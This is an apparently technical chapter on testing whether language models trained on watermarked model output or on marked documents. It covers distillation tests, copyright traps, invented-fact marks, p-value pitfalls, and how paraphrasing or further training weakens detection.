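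Watermarks that change only the source of randomness also leave a trace, because a given key favors the same words each time a sequence recurs. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on watermarked continuations of Wikipedia articles, then scored 30,000 tokens of each model's own writing. Aaronson's scheme left at least as strong a trace as the green list. The number of preceding tokens that the hash function used mattered far more than the choice of scheme. For the green list, a typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with one token, $10^{-10}$ with two, and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so a model has fewer chances to learn what follows each one, and the tester finds fewer of them to score.

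### Counting the suspect model's predictions

A developer that has the weights of a rival's model can start by having its own model write new watermarked text of the kind the rival probably used, such as answers to instructions. It then runs the suspect model over each passage and, at every position, records the token to which that model assigns the highest probability. Each prediction is based on the passage's own preceding tokens, not on the suspect model's earlier predictions. Watermarked passages are useful because they contain many of the sequences after which the suspect model could have learned to prefer certain tokens.

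The developer then discards repeated contexts and uses the key to look up the green list at each remaining position. It counts how many of the suspect model's predictions are green. (The passage's own tokens are mostly green by design, so they don't count.) If the suspect model has no connection with the key, each prediction is green with probability $g$, and the chance of $G$ or more green predictions out of $N$ is

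$$p = \sum_{j=G}^{N} \binom{N}{j} g^j (1-g)^{N-j}.$$

Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions with $g = 0.25$. About 56,250 of them would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 205. A p-value of 0.00001 requires about 880 more, which raises the green share from 25% to 25.4%. In a 200-token passage, the same increase would add less than one green token.

A developer that can see only the rival's generated text has to prompt the model and score its replies. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 10,000 prompts. They ignored tokens that followed sequences rarely found in the developer's watermarked output, since those tokens could add only noise. In one test with 75,000 scored tokens, this filter lowered the p-value from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$. The prompting took about five hours on one older GPU, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

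### What 5% of the data can reveal

For the main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in total. The watermark used the two preceding tokens, a green share of 0.25 and a strong bonus of $\delta = 3$. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in various proportions and fine-tuned an earlier model, Llama-1-7B, on each mixture for three passes over the data.

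The results depended on the tester's access and on whether the tester knew the training text. A developer knows the text if it has saved everything its model wrote for the rival, but not if the rival used accounts the developer can't identify.

| Training text | Watermarked share | p-value with the weights | p-value with generated text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1% | below $10^{-30}$ | below $10^{-10}$ |
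| Unknown | 5% | below $10^{-5}$ | above $10^{-5}$ |
| Unknown | 10% | below $10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-5}$ |

Many real cases would fall between known and unknown training text, because a rival may throw away most of the answers it collects. Sander and colleagues simulated this with access to the model's weights and with watermarked text making up 5% of the training data. When only one in a thousand of the saved answers had gone into training, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$, little better than when the training text was unknown. When one in ten had, it was below $10^{-30}$.

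A wrong guess about the kind of text the rival used weakens the test. Sander and colleagues prompted a model fine-tuned on watermarked English with the openings of Wikipedia articles. English prompts gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$, but prompts in four other languages gave p-values between about $10^{-8}$ and 0.01. A developer that doesn't know what the rival used can test several kinds of text and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms.

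Each p-value is a typical result over several batches of test text, but Sander and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the signal would vary if the rival repeated its training. Fine-tuning for three passes on a small dataset also makes the watermark easier to detect. With fully watermarked data and 10,000 scored predictions, the p-value was about $10^{-33}$ after three passes and $10^{-21}$ after one. It was $10^{-11}$ when they used QLoRA, a method that uses less memory and trains only a small set of added weights. A developer can't assume that watermarked text making up 5% of a vast pretraining set would be as easy to detect, and further training can weaken the signal.

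### Two kinds of false alarm

The test feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, and even a model that wasn't trained on watermarked output may copy from that text. Suppose a passage reads "The weather is nice. The weather is nice", and "nice" is green after "weather is". Any competent model will predict "nice" the second time, because the phrase appears earlier in the passage. The same thing happens with generated text if a watermarked prompt contains a sentence to correct and the reply repeats most of it.

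Sander and colleagues ran the test on a model that had never trained on watermarked text, so its p-values should have averaged 0.5. When they removed duplicates in the usual way but left in the copied sequences, the average was 0.053 with access to the model's weights and below $10^{-30}$ with generated text only. The second figure would look like overwhelming proof of training. They fixed the problem by scoring a prediction only if the preceding tokens had not already appeared together in the passage or prompt, which raised the averages to 0.46 and 0.42 respectively.

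A model that never trained on the watermarked output can also cause a false alarm if it resembles the generator. Sander and colleagues chose Llama-1 as the suspect model because its training data differed from Llama-2's, to avoid any bias from a shared base model. Two models with the same base will often rank the same next word as most likely. This alone doesn't bias the test, because the key determines at random whether that word is green. But if the tester keeps only the passages with the strongest watermark, the generator's top-ranked words in those passages will have happened to be green unusually often, and so will the other model's. The surplus might be small, but 0.4 percentage points is enough for a p-value of 0.00001. The tester should therefore choose the passages before looking at their watermark scores.

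Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a study of watermarking existing documents by rewriting them, that removing repeats may not be enough to make p-values valid. Some phrases are far more common than others, so a key that happens to make common phrases green will raise the scores of unmarked text. The researchers tried 50 candidate keys for each setup, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text were closest to what theory predicts, and then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A developer has to test keys before it starts watermarking, because it can't change the key in text already in circulation.

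To check whether copying explains the result, the developer can generate new passages under, say, 99 unused keys and run the whole test again with each. The suspect model cannot have learned those keys, but it can copy from the new passages just as easily. Only rescoring the existing text under unused keys, a good check on an ordinary watermark test, would miss copying here because the copied words are green only under the real key. If the real key doesn't score higher than the other 99, the result doesn't support the developer's claim. If it ranks first, the p-value from this comparison is only 0.01, so a claim of one in 100,000 still depends on the formula.

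### Watermarks in distilled reasoning

Developers often use distillation to teach a small model, the student, to reason like a larger one, the teacher. Mathematical reasoning offers few free choices of words, so students might inherit little of a watermark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TextSeal* with Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text and their own watermark, also called TextSeal. TextSeal is a version of Aaronson's scheme that switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

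The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, generated reasoning for 5,000 mathematics problems under each watermark and once without any. The researchers kept only correct solutions to problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not already solve, which left between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions per version. After fine-tuning, they ran each student on the solutions it was trained on and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions, excluding copied and repeated sequences.

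All three watermarks were clearly detectable in the students. TextSeal gave the lowest p-value, about $10^{-110}$, partly because more of its solutions had passed the filter and partly because the test gave more weight to positions where several words were plausible. Without that weighting, the p-value was about $10^{-84}$. When every student trained on the same amount of data, Aaronson's scheme left the strongest trace. The students still learned from watermarked solutions. On school mathematics problems, the untrained student scored 64.5%, the student trained on unmarked solutions 75.5%, and the three trained on watermarked solutions between 75.2% and 79.9%.

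The SynthID-Text result matters most for the companies that now watermark their text, since Gemini and Claude both use versions of that scheme. But *TextSeal* tested it under close to ideal conditions. The tester had the student's weights and the exact training text, all of it watermarked. The hash function also used three preceding tokens, while the published version of SynthID-Text uses four. In the earlier experiment on Wikipedia text, the green list's signal nearly vanished with four, although that test used only generated text and far fewer tokens. A test with the weights and saved answers could plausibly detect a rival's use of Gemini's output, but detection looks much less likely with generated text alone and no record of the answers.

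### A watermark designed for students to learn

Most watermarks leave a trace in students by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the teacher's words so that a student will learn as much of the pattern as possible. The developer doesn't know which model the rival will train, so it uses another model, called the proxy, as a stand-in. For each candidate token $t$, let $q_t$ be its probability under the proxy, and let $L$ be the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. The software then adds a multiple of

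$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is green}] - L)$$

to the teacher's score for that token, where the bracketed term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.4 and "leaden" 0.1, and only "grey" is red. Then $L = 0.6$, and the three adjustments are 0.20, −0.24 and 0.04. An ordinary green-list watermark would give "overcast" and "leaden" the same bonus. This one gives most of the bonus to "overcast", which a student is more likely to use, so it pushes the teacher less towards odd word choices.

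The formula estimates how much a training step on each token would raise the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Calculating this exactly would take a separate computation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training can shift every token's score about equally easily. They prove that this assumption is true if only the model's last layer changes.

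On school mathematics, at settings that left the teacher equally accurate, the ordinary green-list watermark gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new method gave 0.01. The new method also balanced quality and detection better on dialogue and computer code.

A p-value of 0.01 is modest evidence for an accusation against a competitor, but their formula is deliberately cautious. For $n$ contexts and an average green probability of $\hat{g}$, it is

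$$p = e^{-2n(\hat{g} - g)^2}.$$

With the 225,000 predictions and 25.4% green share in the earlier example, this gives a p-value of about 0.001, compared with 0.00001 from the binomial formula. Testing more contexts would help, because doubling their number squares the p-value if the green share stays the same, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001. The bigger drawbacks are for the developer, which has to run the proxy alongside its own model for every token and accept some loss of quality.

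Whether an image model inherits a watermark from its training data depends heavily on the kind of watermark. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that models do not inherit existing watermarks designed for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. The paper's own method marks the bits from which Infinity, a different type of generator, builds its pictures. Models trained or fine-tuned on the marked pictures produce pictures that also carry a detectable mark. This helps a developer keep machine-made pictures out of future training data, but it weakens the mark as evidence of origin, since a marked picture may come from Infinity or from a model trained on its output.

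### From an inherited signal to a charge of distillation

A convincing positive result shows that the suspect model, or an earlier model from which the rival built it, learned from text marked with the developer's key. The rival may have collected that text deliberately, in breach of the developer's terms. It may also have copied web pages where other people had posted answers from the developer's model, or paid workers to write training examples without knowing that they used a chatbot. Sander and colleagues cite evidence that some crowd workers have used ChatGPT for such work. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model could also end up with the signal in its own model without handling any watermarked text.

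Saved answers can help separate these explanations. Suppose the developer suspects a group of accounts of collecting answers for a rival. It can run the test on the answers it sent to those accounts and again on new watermarked answers to the same prompts. If the rival's model picked up the signal from the wider web, the two results should be similar. A much stronger signal on the saved answers would suggest that the model trained on them, as in the experiments with known training text. The account holders could still have published the answers for anyone to copy, so the developer would also need to search for public copies.

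Account records can show that somebody requested millions of answers, but not that a particular model learned from them. Responding to claims that companies were distilling competitors' models, Xu and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the parties lacked statistically grounded ways to support such claims. A watermark signal inherited by the accused model could provide that support, although only the accuser would hold the key to test for it.

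The test also works only on output generated after the developer began watermarking. Anthropic, for example, introduced its watermark in the second half of 2026, so a rival that trained only on earlier Claude answers could not have inherited it. Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024, so it could test for earlier copying if it kept the keys.

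## Marking documents before they are published

The owner of a collection, such as a publisher, can also hold a secret key by putting a randomly chosen mark into its documents before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues showed that the owner can later test a model for the mark with a known false positive rate. The test requires no held-out set, but the owner needs to know how many documents to mark and how far it can alter them before readers object.

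### Random strings and lookalike letters

The simplest mark is a string of random characters. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add one such string to the end of every document in a collection. A publisher could hide the string in the code of a web page, where readers won't see it. To test a model, the researchers compute its average loss on the string and on many other strings generated the same way. The p-value is the share of those other strings that have a lower loss.

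The first experiments used models with 70 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. The loss on the string fell quickly as the number of marked documents grew, but marking more than 200 added little. Beyond that point, the length of the string determined how strong the evidence could get. Average loss varies less among long random strings than among short ones, so a long string that the model has learned stands out more clearly.

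Wei and colleagues tested a large model using marks that had got into its training data by accident. The model was BLOOM, which is open and has 176 billion parameters, and the marks were hashes, long random-looking codes that are common in StackExchange posts. BLOOM's training data includes many of these posts and is searchable, so the researchers could count how often each hash appeared. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes were more than ten standard deviations from the random alternatives after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a result that strong. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, because nearly all of these were in a single document and so appeared in fewer separate training steps. An owner should therefore spread a mark over many documents.

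Wei and colleagues' other mark replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A secret seed determines which letters to replace in each word, out of 28 possible substitutions. The text looks the same to readers but is tokenized differently. For example, "have" is normally one token and can become three or four rare ones. With 256 marked documents, this mark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. It gets weaker if several owners use it, because the training data then contains many of the possible spellings of each common word and no owner's version stands out. Random strings don't have this problem, because there are far more possible strings than owners could use.

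Lookalike letters also interfere with software that reads the text. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, applied them to benchmarks and found that Llama-3 8B's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 68.9% to 44.3%. They warn that such marks can also disrupt search and indexing, which would be a serious problem for a publisher that depends on search traffic. A developer who knows about the substitution can undo it by converting the letters back.

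### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fake streets, and dictionary editors made-up words, to catch rivals who copied their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They had a language model generate passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted one passage into each book between one and 1,000 times. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

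A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748. With 100 repetitions the AUC was 0.639, and a 25-token trap reached only 0.557 even with 1,000 repetitions. The best test on books without traps had an AUC of 0.524. Traps with unpredictable wording were easier to detect than traps in ordinary prose.

These are discouraging numbers for a novelist. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment, so the trap would double the book's length. Even then the evidence from one book would be weak. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 would mean detecting about one trap in twelve at a false positive rate of 1%. (Meeus and colleagues don't report p-values for single traps, but an owner could get one by generating 999 more passages with the same settings and ranking the real trap among them.)

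BLOOM needed far fewer repetitions, probably because it has over a hundred times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and was trained on much less data. This suggests that no fixed number of copies will work for every model. A news site can repeat a trap more easily than a novelist can, because it can hide the same trap in thousands of articles. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a crawler also used for Common Crawl picked it up.

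Exact copies are easy to remove, however, and developers routinely delete duplicated text to improve their data. Most delete only duplicate documents, which leaves traps in the data, but some also delete repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore studies "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly. It concedes that a developer looking for traps could still remove them.

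### Invented facts

A mark can also be an invented fact instead of a fixed string of words. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model then wrote many different documents about it. To test a suspect model, they compare its loss on a statement of the original details with its loss on 1,000 versions with other countries and ingredients.

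A small model gave a significant result at every document length tested when its 100 million training tokens included 256 or more watermark documents. The signal weakened as the training data grew to a billion tokens. In a larger test, OLMo-7B, an open model, was trained further on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, and the true details scored 5.4 standard deviations below the alternatives. The pie documents made up roughly half a percent of the added text, which is a high proportion.

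This is one of the few marks that an owner can test by asking the model questions, without log-probabilities. After further training on trivia questions, the OLMo model gave the right details about the pie 76.5% of the time. The evidence can be very strong if the owner chose the details at random. Suppose a publisher draws each of four details from its own list of 50. A model that wasn't trained on text about the pie, and gives one answer to each question, has at most one chance in 6.25 million of getting all four right. The tester must make sure that the chatbot isn't looking the pie up on the web.

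Invented facts are also harder to filter out. Cui and colleagues ran a standard filter for repeated passages, which removed about half the copies of a fixed text but none of the pie documents. They then looked for short phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and loss, which exposed the fixed texts and the random strings, but the pie documents looked like the rest of the data.

An obvious objection is that the publisher is putting false statements on its website. Cui and colleagues reply that ordinary visitors never see the hidden text and that it harms only unauthorized scrapers. But search engines and paying customers may collect the same pages, so the publisher would have to give them clean copies. A medical publisher would presumably avoid false statements about drugs.

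### Rewriting the text itself

An owner who doesn't want to add anything can change the wording instead. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms, which makes it easier to detect that a model was trained on the text. To know the false positive rate, the owner would also need to make some of the choices at random. A convenient way to do this is to have a language model paraphrase each document under a secret watermark key.

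Rastogi and colleagues do this several times for each document, each time with a different key. They publish one version and keep the others private. If a model was trained on the published version, its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, should be lower on that version than on the private ones. For document $i$ with $m$ private versions, the difference is

$$d_i = \text{PPL}(\text{public}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j}).$$

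A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is below zero. Suppose 600 documents have an average difference of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The test statistic is $-0.1/(0.8/\sqrt{600})$, or −3.1, and the p-value is about 0.001. The test compares each document only with other versions of itself, so differences between documents in subject and difficulty largely cancel out. Using more than five private versions brought almost no further benefit.

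They tested this by rewriting four benchmarks, adding them to 6.7 billion tokens, and continuing to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the combined data. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007, and subsets of 600 questions were enough for a p-value of about 0.001. Paraphrasing without the watermark gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. In a separate run, the p-value was about $10^{-12}$ for 500 research paper abstracts and 0.002 for 44 newsletter posts, tested paragraph by paragraph.

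They argue that the comparison also handles the Harry Potter problem, because the private versions have the same meaning as the public one, so anything written about the work should affect the model's results on all of them equally. That holds for reviews and summaries but not for quotations, which repeat the public wording. A positive result therefore shows that the developer trained on the marked wording, but perhaps from a quotation on somebody else's page.

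For benchmarks, rewriting does little harm. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rewrote benchmarks so that up to 80% of the tokens were green and found that models scored about the same as before. One small model's score rose from 38% to 42%, but it also rose on unwatermarked paraphrases.

*Leave No TRACE* applies the idea to fine-tuning data and needs only the suspect model's replies. The owner rewrites a dataset with SynthID-Text and later asks the suspect model the dataset's questions. From 100,000 tokens of replies, the test scores the 40,000 where another model's predictions are least certain, because the watermark has the most influence there. Across four datasets and three models, the p-values ranged from about $10^{-172}$ to 0.05. Marking half of a medical dataset was enough for a p-value below $10^{-30}$. All the models were trained on the data three times,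 much more exposure than a newspaper archive would usually get in pretraining.

### A million random keys

In July 2026, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared a watermark test with ordinary loss-based tests on the same documents. They used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, and 1,500 documents about invented events, which no model could have seen. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and paraphrased each group with its own green-list key. They mixed the documents into ordinary web text and fine-tuned models on 131 million tokens in total, making one to 16 passes over the marked documents. For each marked model, they trained a control model on the same documents in their original wording.

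To test a suspect model, the researchers run it on the marked documents and count how many of its top predictions are green, as in the test for distillation. They found that the standard formula for the p-value could be wrong even after they removed repeated contexts, so they instead score the same predictions under a million random keys and rank the real key among them. If it comes 50th, the p-value is 50 in a million, or 0.00005.

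The table gives AUCs for the smallest groups, which have about 94 documents per key. One pass over such a group is about 71,000 tokens, or 0.05% of the training run.

| Passes | Watermark test, separate documents | Watermark test, exact training chunks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

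The first column of results is the realistic one. The second assumes that the tester knows exactly how the training software joined documents into chunks of 4,096 tokens, which a real owner wouldn't know. With 375 documents per key and a single pass, the realistic AUC was still only 0.56.

Plain loss looks far better, but it had easier conditions. The loss-based tests need the model's loss on each document, while the watermark test needs only its top prediction at each position. An AUC of 1 also means only that every model trained on the documents had a lower average loss than every model that wasn't. An accuser with a single model would still need matched unused documents or comparison models, while the watermark test gives a p-value without either. (Pooling also did much of the work. For single documents after one pass, the AUC of the loss was about 0.60.)

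The researchers then diluted the marked text much further, in training runs of 10 billion tokens. One pass over 750 marked documents made up about 0.005% of the data, and the watermark test could not distinguish the marked models from their clean counterparts. After 16 passes, models trained from scratch gave the lowest p-value the test allows, one in a million. Models that started from the finished Qwen checkpoint gave much weaker results, with typical p-values of 0.0002 or 0.007 depending on how the repetitions were spaced. Each schedule had only two marked and two clean models, so these results are rough. Frontier developers train from scratch, which helps the test, but they use so much more data that one marked archive would be a far smaller share of it.

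Rastogi and colleagues also started from an existing checkpoint, and they detected even more dilute text after one pass. This is most likely because their test uses the full log-probabilities. Training on a document makes its exact wording slightly more probable long before it changes which word the model ranks first, so counting green top predictions misses most of this change. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' loss-based tests also worked well after a single pass. Owners should therefore keep private versions and compare them if they can get log-probabilities, and count green predictions only if the developer won't provide more.

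### A key that scores high on clean models

One of the keys that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used with the 750-document groups scored higher than its partner on clean models, which had never trained on marked text. The difference appeared in fine-tuning and in the long runs that started from the Qwen checkpoint, but there was little sign of it in models trained from scratch. Something about that key happened to match what the checkpoint had already learned.

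The p-values are still correct on average. Pooled over many keys, the p-values of clean models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A false positive rate of 1% means that about one owner in a hundred will draw a key that ranks in the top 1% on a model that never saw the documents. But that owner keeps the key, and it may score high on every model built from the same checkpoint, so a second positive result from another of those models adds much less evidence than it seems to. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have filtered out such keys without saying so.

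The clean-model results in *Leave No TRACE* point to a similar problem. None of the 12 tests gave a false positive, and the lowest p-value was 0.10. But six of the 12 p-values were 0.98 or higher, when chance would usually produce none. The formula was clearly inaccurate for those combinations of key and model. Here the error made a false accusation against the developer less likely, but with another key it could make one more likely.

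As in the test for distillation, a model that copies from its input can mislead the random-key ranking, because only the real key shaped that input. Kirchenbauer and colleagues score each context only once to limit this effect, and the even spread of p-values on clean models suggests that it worked.

Before publishing, an owner can also screen for "quiet" keys, which behave normally on clean models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest this, and Fernandez and colleagues did it with their 50 candidates. But the owner may need to test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a key that is quiet today could behave abnormally on it even if the model is clean. The comparison keys should pass the same screen, or the test will be too conservative.

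Private versions allow a better safeguard. Rastogi and colleagues chose one public version for each whole benchmark, so a model's bias toward that version's key would push every difference in the same direction. If the owner instead draws the public version separately for each document, from a fresh set of keys, these biases cancel out over the collection. The owner can also run the test on a model released before the marked documents appeared. A high score for that model would show that something other than training on those documents is responsible.

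### The price of a mark

Unlike adding hidden marks, rewriting a document changes what people read. GPT-4 rated 99% of Rastogi and colleagues' rewritten abstracts as at least acceptable, but human authors were less satisfied. Of the 40 abstracts they reviewed, they preferred the new version of 4 and accepted another 24, but wanted small changes to 11 and major changes to one. A newspaper that had to correct 30% of its paraphrases would need many editors, and it couldn't paraphrase quotations. Rewriting is also unsuitable for poems and contracts, where the exact wording matters.

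Fernandez and colleagues found that adding a watermark by paraphrasing works well for books and Wikipedia articles. Larger language models preserved the meaning better, while smaller ones could embed a stronger mark because they were less certain of the next word. Code was much harder to mark because the rewritten program still has to work. Rewriting can also make fine-tuning data less useful. In *Leave No TRACE*, one model's answers to medical questions moved noticeably further from the reference answers after training on rewritten data, although models trained on rewritten mathematics problems solved about as many as before or more.

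A mark works only if it is in the copy that the developer collects. A hidden string on a newspaper's website won't be in a scan of the printed paper, and it may be lost when a partner site republishes the article. Failing to detect the mark therefore doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on the text. The owner must also be able to prove that it drew the mark at random and before publication, for instance by leaving a sealed record of the key and the alternatives with a third party. Otherwise the developer can argue that the owner tried many keys and kept the one that fit.

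Marking does not help with work that is already public. A publisher can reissue its archive with marks, but a positive result would show that the developer collected the reissue, and the test would not detect a model trained only on the old copies.

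## How paraphrase and further training change the results

A developer can watermark its output and a publisher can mark its archive, but neither controls what others later do with the text. Someone may paraphrase a generated text before an auditor sees it. A developer may paraphrase documents before training on them, or train a finished model on more data. If the developer releases the weights, other companies can fine-tune the model. A test can work well after one of these changes and fail after another, so calling it robust means little unless the report names the change.

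### When somebody rewords a generated text

The 200-token passage in the earlier example had 80 green tokens, 30 more than expected by chance. Suppose an editor's rewording removes the watermark from half the tokens. Those tokens are now green only at the chance rate, so the surplus falls to 15, the count to 65 and $z$ from 4.9 to 2.45. The p-value rises from about 5 in 10 million to 0.007. A text four times as long, reworded to the same degree, would have 260 green tokens out of 800. That is a surplus of 60 against a standard deviation of 12.2, which brings $z$ back to 4.9. If only a share $s$ of the surplus survives, the tester needs $1/s^2$ times as much text to reach the same $z$. If a tenth survives, the tester needs 20,000 tokens instead of 200.

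Rewording removes a larger share of the watermark evidence than the share of words it changes, because each green list depends on the tokens before it. A token counts as evidence only if the editor keeps both it and the tokens that determine its list. If the editor keeps each token with probability 0.8, about 64% of positions stay intact when the list depends on one preceding token, but only 33% do when it depends on four, as in SynthID-Text. Rijo reported that changing 25% of the words lowers the detection rate of OpenAI's test from about 80% to 17%.

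*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that a test for SynthID-Text detected 99.9% of unaltered watermarked passages at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 35.1% of paraphrased ones. After German or French translation, it detected less than 2%. With a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, the test flagged 5.1% of the German translations and 5.7% of the French ones, so it barely distinguished them from human writing.

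*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. After another model paraphrased the watermarked text, its detection test caught 34.9% of passages from one mixture-of-experts model and 57.0% from a second. The paraphrases kept most of the meaning, scoring 0.63 against the originals on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. The test wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unwatermarked text.

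Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect only if some of the watermark's signal survives editing. In the experiments in *VOW* (2026), most watermarks kept an AUC above 0.95 after synonym replacement, given enough tokens. None remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, paraphrased the text. For one watermark, the true positive rate after paraphrasing was highest on short passages and approached zero as the passages got longer.

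*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports the worst results. After a paraphrase, the test no longer detected SynthID-Text in 58 of the 59 passages where it had detected it before, and the tests for two versions of the green list missed every passage they had previously detected. But the tests had detected only 17% to 30% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, far fewer than in other studies, and a passage that barely reaches the threshold needs little rewording to fall below it. The same paper cites a 2025 result in which SynthID-Text's true positive rate was 49.8% after a paraphrase and 23.2% after translation.

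These results vary too much with the length of the text, the threshold and the paraphrasing model to give a single survival rate. They all show, however, that we can learn almost nothing from a negative result on a text that somebody may have paraphrased. A strong positive result keeps its value, because rewording does not add a watermark to unmarked text unless the paraphrasing model has its own. If Claude rewords an article that ChatGPT wrote, the article may well lose OpenAI's watermark and gain Anthropic's.

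An editor may also leave the generated passage alone and surround it with human writing. If the 200 tokens from the example are part of a 2,000-token report, the surplus is still 30, but the standard deviation for the whole report is 19.4, so $z$ is only 1.5. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues placed 400 watermarked tokens inside Wikipedia text. A test on the whole document gave p-values above 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. A test that searched for the watermarked stretch still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens.

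The search weakens the evidence from any single window, because the tester now looks in many places. A 12,000-token document contains roughly 960 windows of the lengths that the method tries, so a p-value of one in a million for the best window becomes one in a thousand at best. The search also needs reasonably long stretches. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search still worked when Sander and colleagues split the 400 tokens into three pieces, but not when they split them into five.

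### When a developer trains on a paraphrase

Paraphrasing documents before training affects tests of the trained model. Ertan and colleagues imagine a dispute in which the judge cannot see the training data and the accused developer could have rewritten it. They argue that a membership test is reliable evidence only if its result stays the same when the data is paraphrased without changing its meaning.

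To check whether current tests meet this standard, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, on documents from five parts of the Pile for three passes. They also had three commercial-grade language models paraphrase the documents, then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA on each set of paraphrases. A stricter version of the paraphrases also left out names, numbers, dates, headings and other structure. The tester always scored the original documents, whichever version the model had trained on. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five sources for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights.

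| Test | Trained on the original | Trained on a paraphrase | Trained on the stricter paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Loss over compressed size | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Loss compared with a lowercase copy | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| ReCall | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| CON-ReCall | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| One reference model | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
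| Words alone, without the model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

ReCall and CON-ReCall measure how the loss on a document changes when other text comes before it. The control in the last row has an AUC close to 0.5, so members and non-members did not differ noticeably in vocabulary, and the other results reflect training.

Only the test with a reference model was strong before paraphrasing. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 17.2% of members when the model was trained on the originals, 5.8% when it was trained on the paraphrases and 2.4% when it was trained on the stricter version. If a newspaper tested 1,000 articles and the developer had used 100 of them, ordinary paraphrasing would reduce the share of correct accusations from 66% to 39%.

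When Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights, every version was easier to detect, and AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing therefore weakens the evidence without reliably removing it. Using three training passes also makes detection easier. After a single pass in pretraining, most of these tests perform close to chance even without paraphrasing, so paraphrasing can reduce their accuracy only slightly.

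A publisher with a large collection could partly compensate by pooling scores across documents. If the scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.67 for the loss test means that training shifted the average score by about 0.62 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.57 means a shift of about 0.26. To expect a $z$ of 3, a tester would need about 50 documents on each side at an AUC of 0.67 and about 260 at 0.57. Both figures assume that the comparison documents match as well as they did in this experiment. A small mismatch would distort the result more at 0.57, because the shift from training is smaller.

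Whether training on a paraphrase counts as training on the work depends on what the accuser claims. If the claim is that a particular document was in the training data, a developer who used only a paraphrase can truthfully deny it, and a test that detects the paraphrase has given a false positive. If the claim is that the developer used the work, the same test result is correct. The AUC of 0.71 in the table could therefore count as a flaw or as a modest success.

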